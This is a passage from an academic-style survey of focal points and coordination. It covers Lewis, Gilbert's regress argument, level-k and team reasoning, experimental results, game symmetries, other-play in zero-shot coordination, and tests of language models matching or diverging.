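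Precedent can therefore guide people only if they share inductive standards, meaning that they find the same patterns natural to continue. Lewis thought that people mostly do, and he treated this as a fact about them rather than a consequence of their rationality. Cubitt and Sugden (2003) reconstruct his theory more formally in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*. They argue that game theorists overlooked much of it because others later defined common knowledge and convention independently. Lewis had analysed how people could reason their way to common knowledge, and he had given induction and salience a central part in sustaining conventions.

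A perfect record of success can fit more than one rule, so a person can still learn the wrong one. Sugden imagines a newcomer to Oberlin who has had four calls cut off. Each time, she had made the call, and she rang back and got through. She could conclude "I ring back" or "the caller rings back". If she follows the first rule when a friend's call to her is cut off, she will ring while her friend is also ringing and get a busy signal. Sugden thinks that the first rule may come to mind more easily but that she has better reason to follow the second. A large town is unlikely to have a convention about her in particular, and the original caller already has the other person's number.

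He argues that shared standards also affect which conventions arise in the first place. If, by chance, 90 per cent of recent cut-off calls in the town ended with the caller ringing back, people might notice this and begin to rely on it. Suppose instead that 90 per cent fitted a pattern in which the caller rang back on Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays and the other person rang back on the remaining days. This pattern is just as regular, but people are less likely to expect it to continue, so it is less likely to become a convention.

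### Where frames come from

All of these theories assume some agreement about what is worth noticing. Lewis assumed that people find the same analogies natural, and Bacharach and Stahl treat the proportion of players with each frame as given. Janssen concedes that theories like his own still presuppose a kind of primary salience, because players can rely on a match only if they have similar ideas about what others notice.

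*Epistemic Foundations of Salience-Based Coordination* (Zachník, 2021) gives an example in which two people must choose the same drink from whisky, wine, water, beer and sherry. If they sort the drinks by whether they contain alcohol, they are certain to match by choosing water, but have only a one in four chance of matching if each picks an alcoholic drink at random. But whisky is the only spirit, so players who sorted the drinks into spirits and others would be just as sure of matching on whisky. The theory favours water because the theorist has supplied the first attribute and not the second. An experimenter could find out which attribute people think of, but that wouldn't explain why they think of it. Zachník doubts that anyone could list all the factors that make an option salient, partly because cultures differ so much.

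Variable frame theory, as Bacharach and Stahl state it, has particular trouble when there are only two options. Any attribute that separates them puts each in a group of its own. The groups are the same size, so symmetry disqualification prevents the players from favouring either. The theory predicts an even split between heads and tails, but most people who are trying to match say heads. The level-k version does no better, because its level-0 players also split evenly and give the higher levels nothing to respond to.

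Many familiar focal points raise the same difficulty. Most matchers in the 1994 experiment chose the rose as their flower, but every flower has its own name, so having one doesn't make the rose unique. A theorist could add an attribute that only the rose has, such as being the flower that people think of first. The theory would then correctly predict the rose, but salience would again be one of the descriptions, as it was in Gauthier's account of the two trains.

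## Whether salience gives a reason to choose

The players may have no reason to name the rose, even if both see that it stands out and each knows that the other sees it. In *Rationality and Salience*, Gilbert (1989) argued that they have no such reason if they can rely only on their rationality. She accepted that people tend to choose what stands out, and that they are lucky to do so, but claimed that reasoning doesn't produce this tendency.

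### Sally and Joe

In Gilbert's example, a kidnapper holds two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each has a board with red, blue, yellow and purple squares, and a button next to each square. At 12.15 each must press one button. If they press the same colour they go free, and if not they both die. While they wait, the kidnapper plays them a radio report about the President's birthday party, where the tablecloths, the waiters' jackets and all the food will be red. Red now stands out for both, and this is common knowledge.

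Gilbert assumes that Sally and Joe reason without error, use all the relevant information they have and want to live, and that this is common knowledge too. Sally can see that she should press red if Joe will. To work out whether he will, she looks at the problem from his side and sees that he should press red if she will, so he is trying to work out what she will do. However often she repeats these steps, she never reaches a "should" that doesn't depend on what the other person does. She could go through the same steps for blue.

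Probabilities don't help. Sally has a reason to press red if she thinks Joe is more likely to press red than any other colour, but she needs some ground for thinking so. If she just starts with a high probability for red, she might as well have started with a high probability for blue.

Gilbert agrees that Sally would have a reason to choose what stands out if she believed that people usually do, and that Joe therefore probably will. But that reason would depend on a fact about people's habits, and Gilbert wanted to know whether reasoning alone could explain those habits, which it can't do if it has to start from them.

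Gilbert adds a case in which the radio instead reports that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will avoid it no matter what. Red now stands out more than ever, but only because neither of them will press it. She finds it hard to believe that such salience gives even a weak reason to choose red. This case is less convincing than the regress, because a defender of salience could say that salience gives a reason only when the players know nothing else about what each other will do.

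The philosopher Jane Heal argued in 1978 that both players have a good reason to choose the salient option because doing so is the only way to coordinate, or at least the easiest and most reliable. Gilbert replies that the players would coordinate just as well if they both pressed blue. Choosing red is more reliable only if people tend to choose what stands out, and Heal said her argument didn't need that assumption. Gilbert grants that if anything can help Sally and Joe, it must be salience, but it doesn't follow that salience helps.

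She makes a similar reply to Gauthier, who thought players could redescribe their options as seeking salience or ignoring it. Sally has a reason to redescribe her options this way only if Joe will do the same, so the regress that arose in choosing a button arises again in choosing a description.

### When one outcome is better for everyone

The objection also applies to games in which some matches are better than others. Gilbert's *Rationality, coordination, and convention* (1990) argues that even when a single outcome is best for everyone, rational agents will not necessarily reach it. In Hi-Lo, that outcome is matching on High. With payoffs of 2 for matching on High and 1 for matching on Low, Ann does better by choosing High only if she thinks Bob will choose it with probability above 1/3. The same is true for Bob. If each is more than two-thirds sure that the other will choose Low, both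 will choose Low, and their expectations will be correct.

Game theorists have often dealt with this by adding a principle. One example is payoff dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten included in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection. Under this principle, rational players reject any equilibrium if another one gives every player more, so they choose High. Like Gauthier's Principle of Coordination, though, payoff dominance is an assumption about where rational players end up, and it doesn't show how Ann could work out that Bob will follow it.

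In another well-known game, the stag hunt, the best outcome is also risky. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces the game to a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which a deer hunter leaves his post to chase a passing hare. It takes two hunters to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Bob: Stag | Bob: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Ann: Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

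Ann and Bob are in equilibrium if both hunt stag or if both hunt hare. Payoff dominance selects the stag equilibrium. But if Ann thinks Bob will hunt stag with probability *p*, she expects 4*p* from stag and 3 from hare, so she should hunt stag only if *p* is above 3/4. If she thinks he is equally likely to do either, she expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare.

In a symmetric game like the stag hunt, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either option, which here is hunting hare. In Hi-Lo the same test favours High, which gives 1 on average compared with 1/2 for Low, so risk dominance and payoff dominance agree. They disagree in the stag hunt, where payoff dominance favours stag. Skyrms concludes that rational players can hunt stag but need some trust in each other to do it.

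Gilbert suggests that people may simply feel drawn to what stands out, and that evolution could have produced this tendency because it is useful when everyone has it. But a habit that is useful when everyone has it does not always spread. Skyrms reviews models of the stag hunt in which members of a population gradually adopt whatever strategy does better. If nearly everyone hunts hare, the few who hunt stag do badly and the population goes back to hare. When players also occasionally change strategy at random, the population still spends almost all its time hunting hare. Stag hunters can take over in models where individuals learn whom to hunt with faster than they change strategies, because stag hunters find each other.

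A tendency to choose what stands out faces a smaller obstacle in a matching game. When partners choose at random, every option has the same chance of a match, so a player who favours red loses nothing. She gains as soon as a few others favour it too.

### Starting from someone who doesn't think strategically

In level-k theory, the regress ends at level-0 players, who do not choose strategically and, in the standard version, are equally likely to choose any option. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory, each player responds to a mixture of all the levels below her own. Researchers applying these theories often assume that no actual player is at level 0 and that level 0 exists only in players' beliefs about others.

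In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player thinks her partner is equally likely to choose High or Low, so she chooses High. A level-2 player expects this and also chooses High, as does everyone above her. In the stag hunt, a level-1 player makes the same assumption about her partner and hunts hare if hunting stag is too risky, and so do all the higher levels. Level-k theory therefore explains why people choose High without assuming that they care about the best joint outcome, but it also predicts that they will miss that outcome when reaching it is risky enough.

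If level-0 players chose all four colours equally often, Sally and Joe would have no reason to prefer one, since matching on any colour earns the same reward. The theory therefore has to assume that level-0 players favour whatever stands out, even if only slightly. If a level-0 Joe would press red 28 per cent of the time and each other colour 24 per cent of the time, a level-1 Sally should press red every time, and so should a level-2 Joe. This is how secondary salience works, and it could explain why the people trying to match in the 1994 experiment agreed so much more often than those who were just picking.

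Sally now has a reason to press red, but only because the theory has given her a belief about what people do, which Gilbert deliberately left out. Gilbert discusses a similar idea from David Lewis, who pointed out that it would be enough if each player believed that the others choose the salient option as a last resort, when they have no better ground for a choice. Everyone could then choose it for a good reason, even if nobody had the tendency they attributed to the others. Gilbert finds something disturbing in this, because all the players would be wrong about each other. A participant in an informal experiment of hers did reason this way, explaining his choice by the "suggestibility" of the others.

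The main objection to level-k theory is that it doesn't specify which options level-0 players favour. A theorist who sees people matching on red can say that level-0 players favour red, and could have said the same of blue if people had matched on blue. If the bias is a real feature of people, it should carry over from one game to another when the labels stay the same. Shaun Hargreaves Heap, David Rojo Arjona and Robert Sugden tested this in *How portable is level-0 behaviour?* (2014). According to the summary by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (2017), a level 0 biased towards odd labels could account for people's choices in a matching game where the option with the odd label was the focal point, but it did poorly in other types of game.

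A defender of the theory could let level 0 vary with the game, but would then need a way to identify it before seeing how people play. Otherwise the theory could be made to fit any result. Faillo and colleagues note that one could even define level 0 as whatever is best for both players together, which they think would make the theory trivial.

### Asking what we should do

In both the regress and level-k theory, Ann asks what she should do given what Bob will do. In team reasoning, she instead asks "What should we do?" She looks for the combination of choices that is best for the two of them and does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both to choose High, so she chooses High. She doesn't need to predict Bob's choice first, because her question is about both choices.

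The idea goes back to work on utilitarianism by David Hodgson in 1967 and Donald Regan in 1980, and Sugden and Bacharach later developed it into a theory of how people play games. Bacharach assumes that each player identifies with the group and that all its members rank the possible outcomes in the same way. The ranking treats the players alike and places an outcome higher if one player gets more and the other gets no less. If a single combination of choices ranks highest, each player does her part in it.

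This applies to Sally and Joe only if both see the options under the same description, as in Bacharach's theory of frames. If they see the board as one colour from the radio and three others, the best plan for the pair is to press red, the radio's colour, because only that plan makes a match certain.

Team reasoning is different from altruism, which would leave the players of Hi-Lo with the same problem. Superrationality has also been proposed as a way to justify choosing High, but it relies on the players being certain to reason alike rather than on their belonging to a group.

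The theory's main difficulty is saying when people reason this way. *Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017) describes what people are "sometimes" motivated to do. Faillo and colleagues list several conditions that theorists have proposed for identifying with a group, including that the game has an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome, that nobody could gain by abandoning the best joint plan, and that the players' payoffs tend to rise and fall together. Hi-Lo meets all of these, which may be why High seems so obvious.

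Gilbert's reply to Gauthier seems to apply here too. Ann has a reason to do her part in the best plan for the pair only if Bob will do his, and he may not be thinking about the pair. Theorists of team reasoning can answer that players find themselves identifying with a group, much as they find themselves noticing colours, rather than deciding to. But this answer concedes part of Gilbert's case, because the players then reach High through their psychology as well as their rationality.

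A team reasoner can also allow for the possibility that her partner isn't one. In the stag hunt, suppose each player reasons as a team member with probability *t* and otherwise hunts hare. If team reasoners hunt stag, players receive 4*t*² + 3(1 − *t*) on average, compared with 3 if everyone hunts hare. Hunting stag is therefore better for the group only if *t* is above 3/4. Ann faced the same threshold when she thought only of herself, so team reasoners still need to trust their partners.

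### Picking, guessing and coordinating

Both theories predict that people will choose High, so researchers needed games in which the predictions differ. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues ran two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham (*Explaining Focal Points*, 2010). According to Aharon and colleagues, who have since given the same questions to language models, each experiment had 14 multiple-choice questions and three sets of instructions. People either picked an answer, guessed what another person would pick, or tried to choose the same answer as a partner.

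The picks show what people choose when they have no strategic reason to prefer one answer, so they can be used as the level-0 choices in cognitive hierarchy theory. A level-1 player who is trying to match and a person who is guessing both have to predict what a picker will choose. Under this theory, people who coordinate should therefore favour the answers that guessers favour. Under team reasoning, they can choose an answer that few people would pick, as long as the rule that selects it identifies one option more clearly than any other rule does.

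Bardsley and colleagues report conflicting results from the two experiments. The one in Amsterdam strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Aharon and colleagues later had a language model sort the answers by the kind of feature that made them stand out. They found that people in Amsterdam leaned towards extreme options when picking or guessing. When coordinating, people moved towards options that were distinctive in another way, and they matched each other more often.

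The researchers also used versions of Hi-Lo whose labels did little to help players coordinate. In a typical game described by Faillo and colleagues, a match on any of four options was worth 10 to each player and a match on the fifth was worth 9. Nothing distinguishes the four better options, so two players who aim for them match only a quarter of the time and get 2.5 on average. They would do much better if both chose the 9. A level-1 player never chooses it, because she assumes her partner is equally likely to choose any of the five options, so each 10 gives her 2 on average and the 9 gives her only 1.8. Higher-level players avoid the 9 too, because they expect their partners to avoid it.

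Large majorities in Amsterdam chose the 9, as team reasoning predicts. In Nottingham people chose all five options about equally often, which fits neither theory. The labels differed between the two cities, and people played these games in between matching games. In the Amsterdam matching games the focal points were odd ones out, so Bardsley and colleagues suggest that people there had got used to looking for the odd one out and noticed that the 9 was one. If so, the Amsterdam result is weaker evidence for team reasoning than it looks, because the matching games may have prompted the answer.

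Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, tried to separate the theories another way, using "risky coordination games". In these games, as in the stag hunt, the payoffs for failing to match lead level-k players away from the best joint outcome. The results favoured team reasoning.

### Eighteen games with three circles

Faillo and colleagues had 126 students at the University of Trento play 18 games to find out which games lead people to reason in which way. In each game, two players saw the same three circles, each listing a payoff in euros for "you" and for "the other". If both chose the same circle, they received those amounts. Otherwise they got nothing. The students changed partners between games and learned no results until the end, when the researchers paid them for one game chosen at random.

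Two of the circles were always equivalent, either because they were identical or because they swapped the players' payoffs, and the third was different. Two players who aimed for the equivalent pair would match only half the time, so the third circle was always the best choice for the team. A level-1 player chooses whichever circle offers her the most. In nine of the 18 games, level-k theory predicts that players above level 0 avoid the third circle, with at most a minor exception. The table gives both players' payoffs in each circle and the results for seven of the games.

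| Equivalent circles | Third circle | Chose the third circle |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 8, 7 | 1.6% |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 13.5% |
| 11, 10 and 10, 11 | 12, 9 | 19.8% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 8, 8 | 43.7% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 9, 9 | 69.0% |
| 11, 9 and 9, 11 | 10, 10 | 88.9% |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 11, 11 | 96.0% |

Neither theory did well across all the games. The researchers set an easy test, which a theory passed if it correctly predicted whether people would choose the third circle more or less often than the one-third expected from random choice. Team reasoning passed in 11 of the 18 games and level-k theory in 12. Both failed in two games, including the one in which the third circle paid 12 and 9.

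Only two of the 126 students chose the third circle when it paid 8 and 7, but 55 did when it paid 8 and 8. One extra euro for one player shouldn't matter to a team reasoner, who would choose the third circle either way, or to a level-k reasoner, who wouldn't choose it in either case. People were much more likely to choose the third circle if it paid both players the same, and less likely if both of the other circles paid more, even though they had no good way to agree on one of those two.

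A dislike of inequality doesn't explain these choices if people otherwise reason as level-k theory assumes. When the third circle paid 9 each, a level-1 player would choose it only if she preferred 9 for both to 10 for herself and 9 for her partner, which means she would give up a euro just to avoid being ahead. More likely, people saw the equal circle as something they could agree on.

The students didn't use the positions of the circles to solve the problem either. With two identical circles paying 10 and a third paying 9, choosing by position would be better than choosing the third only if at least 95 per cent of people agreed on which of the two stood out. In one of the three layouts, people who avoided the third circle chose one of the identical circles 218 times and the other 129 times. At those rates, two such people would match 53 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per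 cent expected by chance.

Faillo and colleagues conclude that people use both kinds of reasoning and that the game affects which one they use. Most of the students followed team reasoning in some games and level-k reasoning in others. But the researchers could observe only choices, and they acknowledge that a different account would fit their main results. Some people may think as a team but fail to notice how hard it is to agree on one of two equivalent circles. They would aim for a 10, and a more careful team reasoner who expected this would do the same. In another experiment by van Elten and Penczynski, players wrote messages recommending a choice, and very few mentioned this difficulty.

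A more direct test would change how strongly people identify with their partners and see whether their choices change. *Testing team reasoning* (2022) reports two studies that used a scale of how far people include another person in their sense of self. The games had several equilibria, and players could tell the options apart only by their payoffs. In an online experiment, the attempt to alter people's group identity did not have the expected effect. People who felt closer to their partners did make more of the choices that team reasoning recommends, but the correlation was only 0.18, so closeness accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation. Because the attempt did not change how close people felt, it is unclear from the correlation whether closeness led them to think as a team.

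## What identical reasoners can and cannot coordinate on

Exact copies can win a matching game without noticing that any option stands out, thinking as a team, or predicting each other. If their procedure is deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same output, two copies that get the same instructions and see the same labels will name the same number. Neither needs a good reason for naming it, so Gilbert's regress doesn't prevent them from matching.

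Ballestero and colleagues prove that two users who run the same deterministic algorithm on the same input get the highest possible payoff when they need to match and the lowest possible payoff in a divergence game, where they need to differ. More thought doesn't help them differ, since whatever leads one copy of the algorithm to switch also leads the other to switch. The same difficulty arises in the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, in which like-minded people can win a prize only if exactly one of them claims it.

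### How copies can come apart

Copies can differ if they randomise independently. When both give all *n* options the same probability, they match with probability 1/*n* and differ with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. No other probabilities would serve them better. If each copy chooses option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, they match with probability Σᵢ *p*ᵢ², and

Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − 1/*n*)² = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ² − 1/*n*.

Two copies that choose independently among *n* options, with the same probabilities, match at least 1/*n* of the time, which is the rate for blind guessing. Their chance of matching exceeds 1/*n* by the sum of the squared differences between each option's probability and 1/*n*, and that sum can't be negative. Two players who reason differently can do worse, because they never match if one always chooses A and the other always chooses B.

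The draws have to be independent. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. The seed is in effect part of the input, so two copies with the same seed always make the same "random" choices.

Other differences in input can make identical reasoners certain to choose differently when they would otherwise have matched. A program that picks the alphabetically first of two options will always match a copy that reads the same words. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that language models often relied on alphabetical order when they wrote programs to play coordination games. They point out that "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. A copy that read the game's description in German would therefore choose the other animal, and the pair would lose a matching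 game but win a divergence game.

A difference in position can also lead the copies to act differently, but only if their procedure uses it. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two Waymo self-driving cars that met at a narrow passage and hesitated, each trying to let the other through. Giving way works well with human drivers who push ahead. The cars were at opposite ends of the passage, but a policy of giving way to oncoming traffic treats both ends alike. A rule that favoured one end would have got them through.

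### Games without shared labels

Two copies that both say "37" match only because the number refers to the same option for both. If each copy sees its own numbering of the options, one copy's 37 may be the other's 61, and they can match only by chance.

Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics imagine that each player in this situation hires a different game theory consultant. A consultant who writes the game down as a table has to label the options, but the partner's consultant may label them differently. Recommending "A" is therefore no help, because "A" means something only in her own table. She can only use differences between the options that any other consultant would also find in the game.

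A symmetry of a game is a way of relabelling the options, and perhaps the players, that leaves all the payoffs unchanged. If a symmetry swaps two options, their payoffs give no reason to prefer either one, so by the principle of insufficient reason the consultant must give them the same probability. Suppose four people sit around a table with four identical objects, and each gets $12 if they all choose the same one. The only advice that respects the symmetries is to choose at random, which succeeds with probability 1/64.

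The advice changes if one object pays a different amount. Suppose two players choose among four objects, three of which pay $12 for a match while the fourth pays *x*. Both players can identify the fourth by its payoff, so they can both choose it and get *x* for certain. If they choose at random among the other three, they match a third of the time and get $4 on average. They should therefore choose the fourth whenever *x* is more than $4, even though a match on any of the others would pay $12.

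Labels can help players coordinate, as payoffs can, but only if they single out one option, as "circle" did among Bacharach's triangles. With two round objects and two square ones that all pay $12, neither shape singles out an object. Players who both habitually put round before square can choose at random between the two round objects and match half the time. Without such a habit, they match a quarter of the time, as if the objects had no labels.

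It isn't always obvious which options are symmetric. In the following game, Middle and Bottom look interchangeable for Ann, because each gives her 10 against one of Bob's options and nothing against the other.

| A hidden difference | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: Top | 6, 6 | 7, 7 |
| Ann: Middle | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: Bottom | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Swapping Middle and Bottom leaves the payoffs unchanged only if Left and Right are also swapped, but swapping those would change the Top row, which has 6 under Left and 7 under Right. Players can therefore identify Middle as the row whose 10 is in the same column as the 6.

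A symmetry can also be hard to see. In another of their examples, a third player decides which of two others wins if their choices match, and the other one wins if they don't. If nothing distinguishes those two people, swapping them also swaps the third player's options, so she has no basis for preferring one, even though each option favours a different person. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics conclude that one has to work out the symmetries among options and among players together.

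Every finite game provably has at least one equilibrium that treats symmetric options alike and symmetric players alike, and often there are several. Further information, such as a label that breaks a symmetry, allows new equilibria and leaves the old ones in place, so there are more equilibria to choose among using the "meta-norm".

### Using past choices as labels

Players who meet repeatedly can create differences that weren't there at the start. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, worked out the best strategies for players who repeat a coordination game and use precedents as focal points. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, explain how this works when the players have no common labels but can see each other's past choices. At first, each player has to treat all the options alike, and both have to use the same strategy.

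With three options, Ann and Bob can be sure of matching by the second round. Each starts by choosing at random, and a third of the time they match and can stay where they are. If they don't match, there is only one option that neither has chosen. Both can identify it, whatever each calls it, so they choose it in the next round and every round after that.

With two options, a mismatch leaves no unchosen option for both to switch to. If Ann and Bob both stay or both switch, they miss each other again. They have no distinct roles to determine who stays and who switches, so they can only keep choosing at random until they match. After five rounds, one pair in 32 will still not have matched. Pairs average one miss before their first match with two options and two-thirds of a miss with three, even though a first-round match is less likely with three.

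Exact copies need independent draws here, even though they are trying to match. If their private labels are opposite, linked draws will make them choose different options in every round.

Goyal and Janssen object that two players who have matched once may not be able to keep matching. With two options, Crawford and Haller let the players either repeat their choices or alternate between the two matches. These plans are equally good, so Ann may repeat while Bob alternates. A third option removes the ambiguity, as with the two London stations, and the players can then each work out on their own the single best joint plan. But Goyal and Janssen note that there is no unique best plan with four options, or with six or more. With four, a mismatch leaves two tried options and two untried ones, and choosing at random within either pair gives the players an even chance of matching next time.

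This is a problem for rational players who may settle ties differently. Exact copies that settle ties by a fixed procedure avoid it, since both will repeat or both will alternate. Goyal and Janssen conclude that rational players need some existing convention in order to learn a new one. Even an instruction to repeat works only if the players agree on what counts as the same action. If one player uses terms like "grue", which refer to different things before and after some date, both could follow the instruction and still accuse each other of switching.

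### Agents that train apart

Researchers in machine learning face a similar problem when they build agents that have to work with strangers. The standard method is self-play, in which an agent plays every role in a game many times and learns whatever earns the most reward. Self-play can produce arbitrary conventions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that have to avoid head-on collisions. Each training run settles on swerving left or right, and either works for robots from the same run. When robots from separate runs meet, half of the pairs crash.

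In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked what independent designers should do if they can agree on a general learning method but not on the agents it produces. In zero-shot coordination, each designer trains an agent alone, and the agents then play together without any practice. The agents learned the same way, but they don't share the chance outcomes of a single training run or labels for the options.

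In the lever game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they pull the same one. If all ten levers pay 1, they can only guess, and they earn 0.1 on average. If one lever pays 0.9 instead, two players who choose among the nine better levers match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one they can both identify without labels, so they should pull it. Most of the people Bardsley and colleagues tested in Amsterdam made the same kind of choice, picking a single 9 over four 10s.

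Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, finds this answer by training each agent with a partner whose labels change at random. If π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, meaning their rules for acting, and *J* is the average reward they earn together, self-play looks for the policies with the highest *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

*J*(π₁, φ(π₂)), averaged over all symmetries φ of the game.

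A policy of always pulling one particular 1-point lever scores 1 in self-play. In other-play it scores 1/9, because the relabelling sends the partner to each of the nine 1-point levers equally often. Relabelling does not move the 0.9 lever, so pulling it still scores 0.9. Hu and colleagues confirmed this by training agents both ways. The self-play agents scored 1 with the partners they had trained with but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs, while the other-play agents scored 0.9 with both.

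*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) builds the restriction into the agent itself. It considers only equivariant policies, which means that relabelling what the agent sees relabels its actions in the same way. The nine equal levers are interchangeable, so an equivariant policy can't favour any one of them, and the best it can do is pull the 0.9 lever.

This advice is good only if the partner follows it too. Self-play agents never pull the 0.9 lever, so anyone who pulls it alongside them earns nothing. Treutlein and colleagues observe that an agent trained to do well with a varied group of self-play agents would choose at random among the nine better levers. Other-play therefore depends on the players being alike in some way, much as team reasoning depends on a partner who also reasons as part of a team.

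Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Other-play raised scores when independently trained agents played together and, in preliminary tests, when agents played with people.

### When other-play has several answers

Hu and colleagues argued that if two designers have no common labels and both use the same learning method, no method can do better than other-play. Treutlein and colleagues showed that this argument assumes there is only one best policy, and that some games have several.

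Their main example has two levers and two rounds. In each round the players get 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. Without labels, they must first choose at random. If they don't match, they choose at random again. If they match, they can both repeat or both switch, and either plan guarantees another match. Goyal and Janssen found this ambiguity in Crawford and Haller's account.

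Both plans are optimal under other-play. The first round is worth 0 on average. Half the time the players match in it, and if they have the same plan, they are then sure to score 1 in the second, so they expect 1/2 in total. If one repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a miss in the second, and they expect −1/2. In the experiments by Treutlein and colleagues, training produced the two plans about equally often. At that rate, agents from separate runs would earn 0 on average, the same as if they had chosen at random in both rounds.

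The obvious remedy is to agree on a way of breaking ties. Treutlein and colleagues had each designer train up to 32 policies with other-play, score them all with the same fixed function and keep the one that scored highest. The scores were arbitrary because the function was a neural network with random settings, but every designer who used it ranked the policies the same way. They proved that this method is optimal when the designers have no common labels, and in their tests it came close to the best possible result.

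They don't consider this solution satisfactory. Designers who can agree on a meaningless scoring function could as easily have agreed on a meaningless convention for the game, which zero-shot coordination is meant to exclude. A tie-break based on simplicity would be less arbitrary, and it might favour repeating over switching. But it relies on the players finding the same things simple, just as Lewis's account of precedent relies on their finding the same patterns natural.

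In another of their games, a tie-break can't help. Two agents again try to match on one of two levers, but one of them also has a separate task at the end, which distinguishes them. After a miss, they are sure to match if one switches and the other stays. Other-play therefore has one agent switch, but the extra task gives no reason to pick either one over the other. Treutlein and colleagues think that sensible strangers would choose at random again. Other-play never learns to do this, because a fixed role scores higher.

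They suggest that designers should be free to share general ideas about learning, but not code, random seeds or other implementation details. They concede that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

### Work since 2021

Other-play also requires someone to supply the game's symmetries. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* shows that finding them is in general as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. Even when the symmetries are known, finding an equilibrium that respects them can be hard. If all players have the same payoffs, it is as hard as the problems solved by gradient descent, which improves a solution step by step until no small change helps. Fast methods exist for some special cases, including games with very many known symmetries.

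Agents may be able to learn to respect symmetries without being given a list of them. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) studied cooperative games in which each agent sees only part of the situation. The agents trained by ordinary self-play, but with an unusually large bonus for keeping their choices random, which discouraged them from drifting by accident towards one of several equivalent options. After training, each agent takes the action its policy makes most probable. The method greatly improved play between separately trained agents. According to Hayler and colleagues, the best methods for zero-shot coordination now score above 24 out of 25 in Hanabi, compared with a little over 20 for experienced human players.

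Forkel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find the best symmetric policy in some games. The lever game suggests why. If both players start by choosing uniformly at random among all ten levers, each 1-point lever earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09, so early training makes them less likely to pull the 0.9 lever, which is the one they should choose.

Hayler and colleagues gave similar problems to language models, which can play from a description of the game without training on it. One test had five equal levers, private numbering and ten rounds. A pair that chooses at random until it matches, and then repeats that choice, would match 6.4 times on average. Players who can see each other's choices can raise this to 8.7 by moving to levers that neither has tried, as Crawford and Haller's players do. Two instances of GPT-5.2 matched 7.2 times, and two of Grok 4.1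 Fast matched 6.1 times.

Another test resembles the lever game with its safe 0.9. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. They gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, but they have no agreed code, and "on means cat" is as good as "on means dog". She can instead pay 5 to remove the wall, which guarantees them a net gain of 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on means cat", so it did well when paired with itself but badly with other models. GPT-5.2, playing as Bob, treated "on means dog" as the natural reading.

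The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical instance. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell from about 75 per cent to about 5 per cent. The rest of the time it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Being identical helps less here than in a matching game because the two instances have different roles and therefore different inputs. The sender's code has to fit the receiver's, and running the same model doesn't guarantee that. Greater ability doesn't reliably help either, since the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

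The researchers then added a short text to both players' instructions, telling them to avoid arbitrary conventions and any assignment of roles that they could just as well reverse. With this text, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast removed the wall every time, but it also stopped them from learning a convention. In a ten-round version of the game, pairs of Grok had averaged 96 points and pairs of GPT-5.2 had averaged 83, because they could find a code that worked and keep it. With the text, both kept taking the safe option and earned 50.

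The ban on reversible roles also appeared to hurt Grok in a game where two players had to cross a fragile bridge separately. Its failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent (50 games per condition), as each player waited for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues think agents do better to be too cautious than to rely on conventions their partners may not share, but they say nobody yet knows how to avoid both problems.

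## Language models that must match or differ

Hayler and colleagues mostly tested language models in games where the labels were private or the players had different roles. When both players see the same ordinary names for the options, language models are very good at choosing the same option and much worse at choosing different ones.

Language models are the closest thing to exact copies that researchers can test. A researcher can ask two instances of the same model the same question, with no contact between them. The instances may still answer differently, because a model draws each piece of text from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Two instances with the same instructions therefore resemble copies that share a mixed strategy and draw from it independently.

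### Sixteen models and 301 people

In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues put 12 open questions to 301 Americans and 16 language models, asking them to name, for example, a city, a colour, a disease or a positive number. Some people only had to give valid answers, others had to match a partner's answers, and the rest had to give different answers from their partner's. Each model answered every question 50 times under each of the three instructions. When a model had to match or differ, it was told that its partner was another language model.

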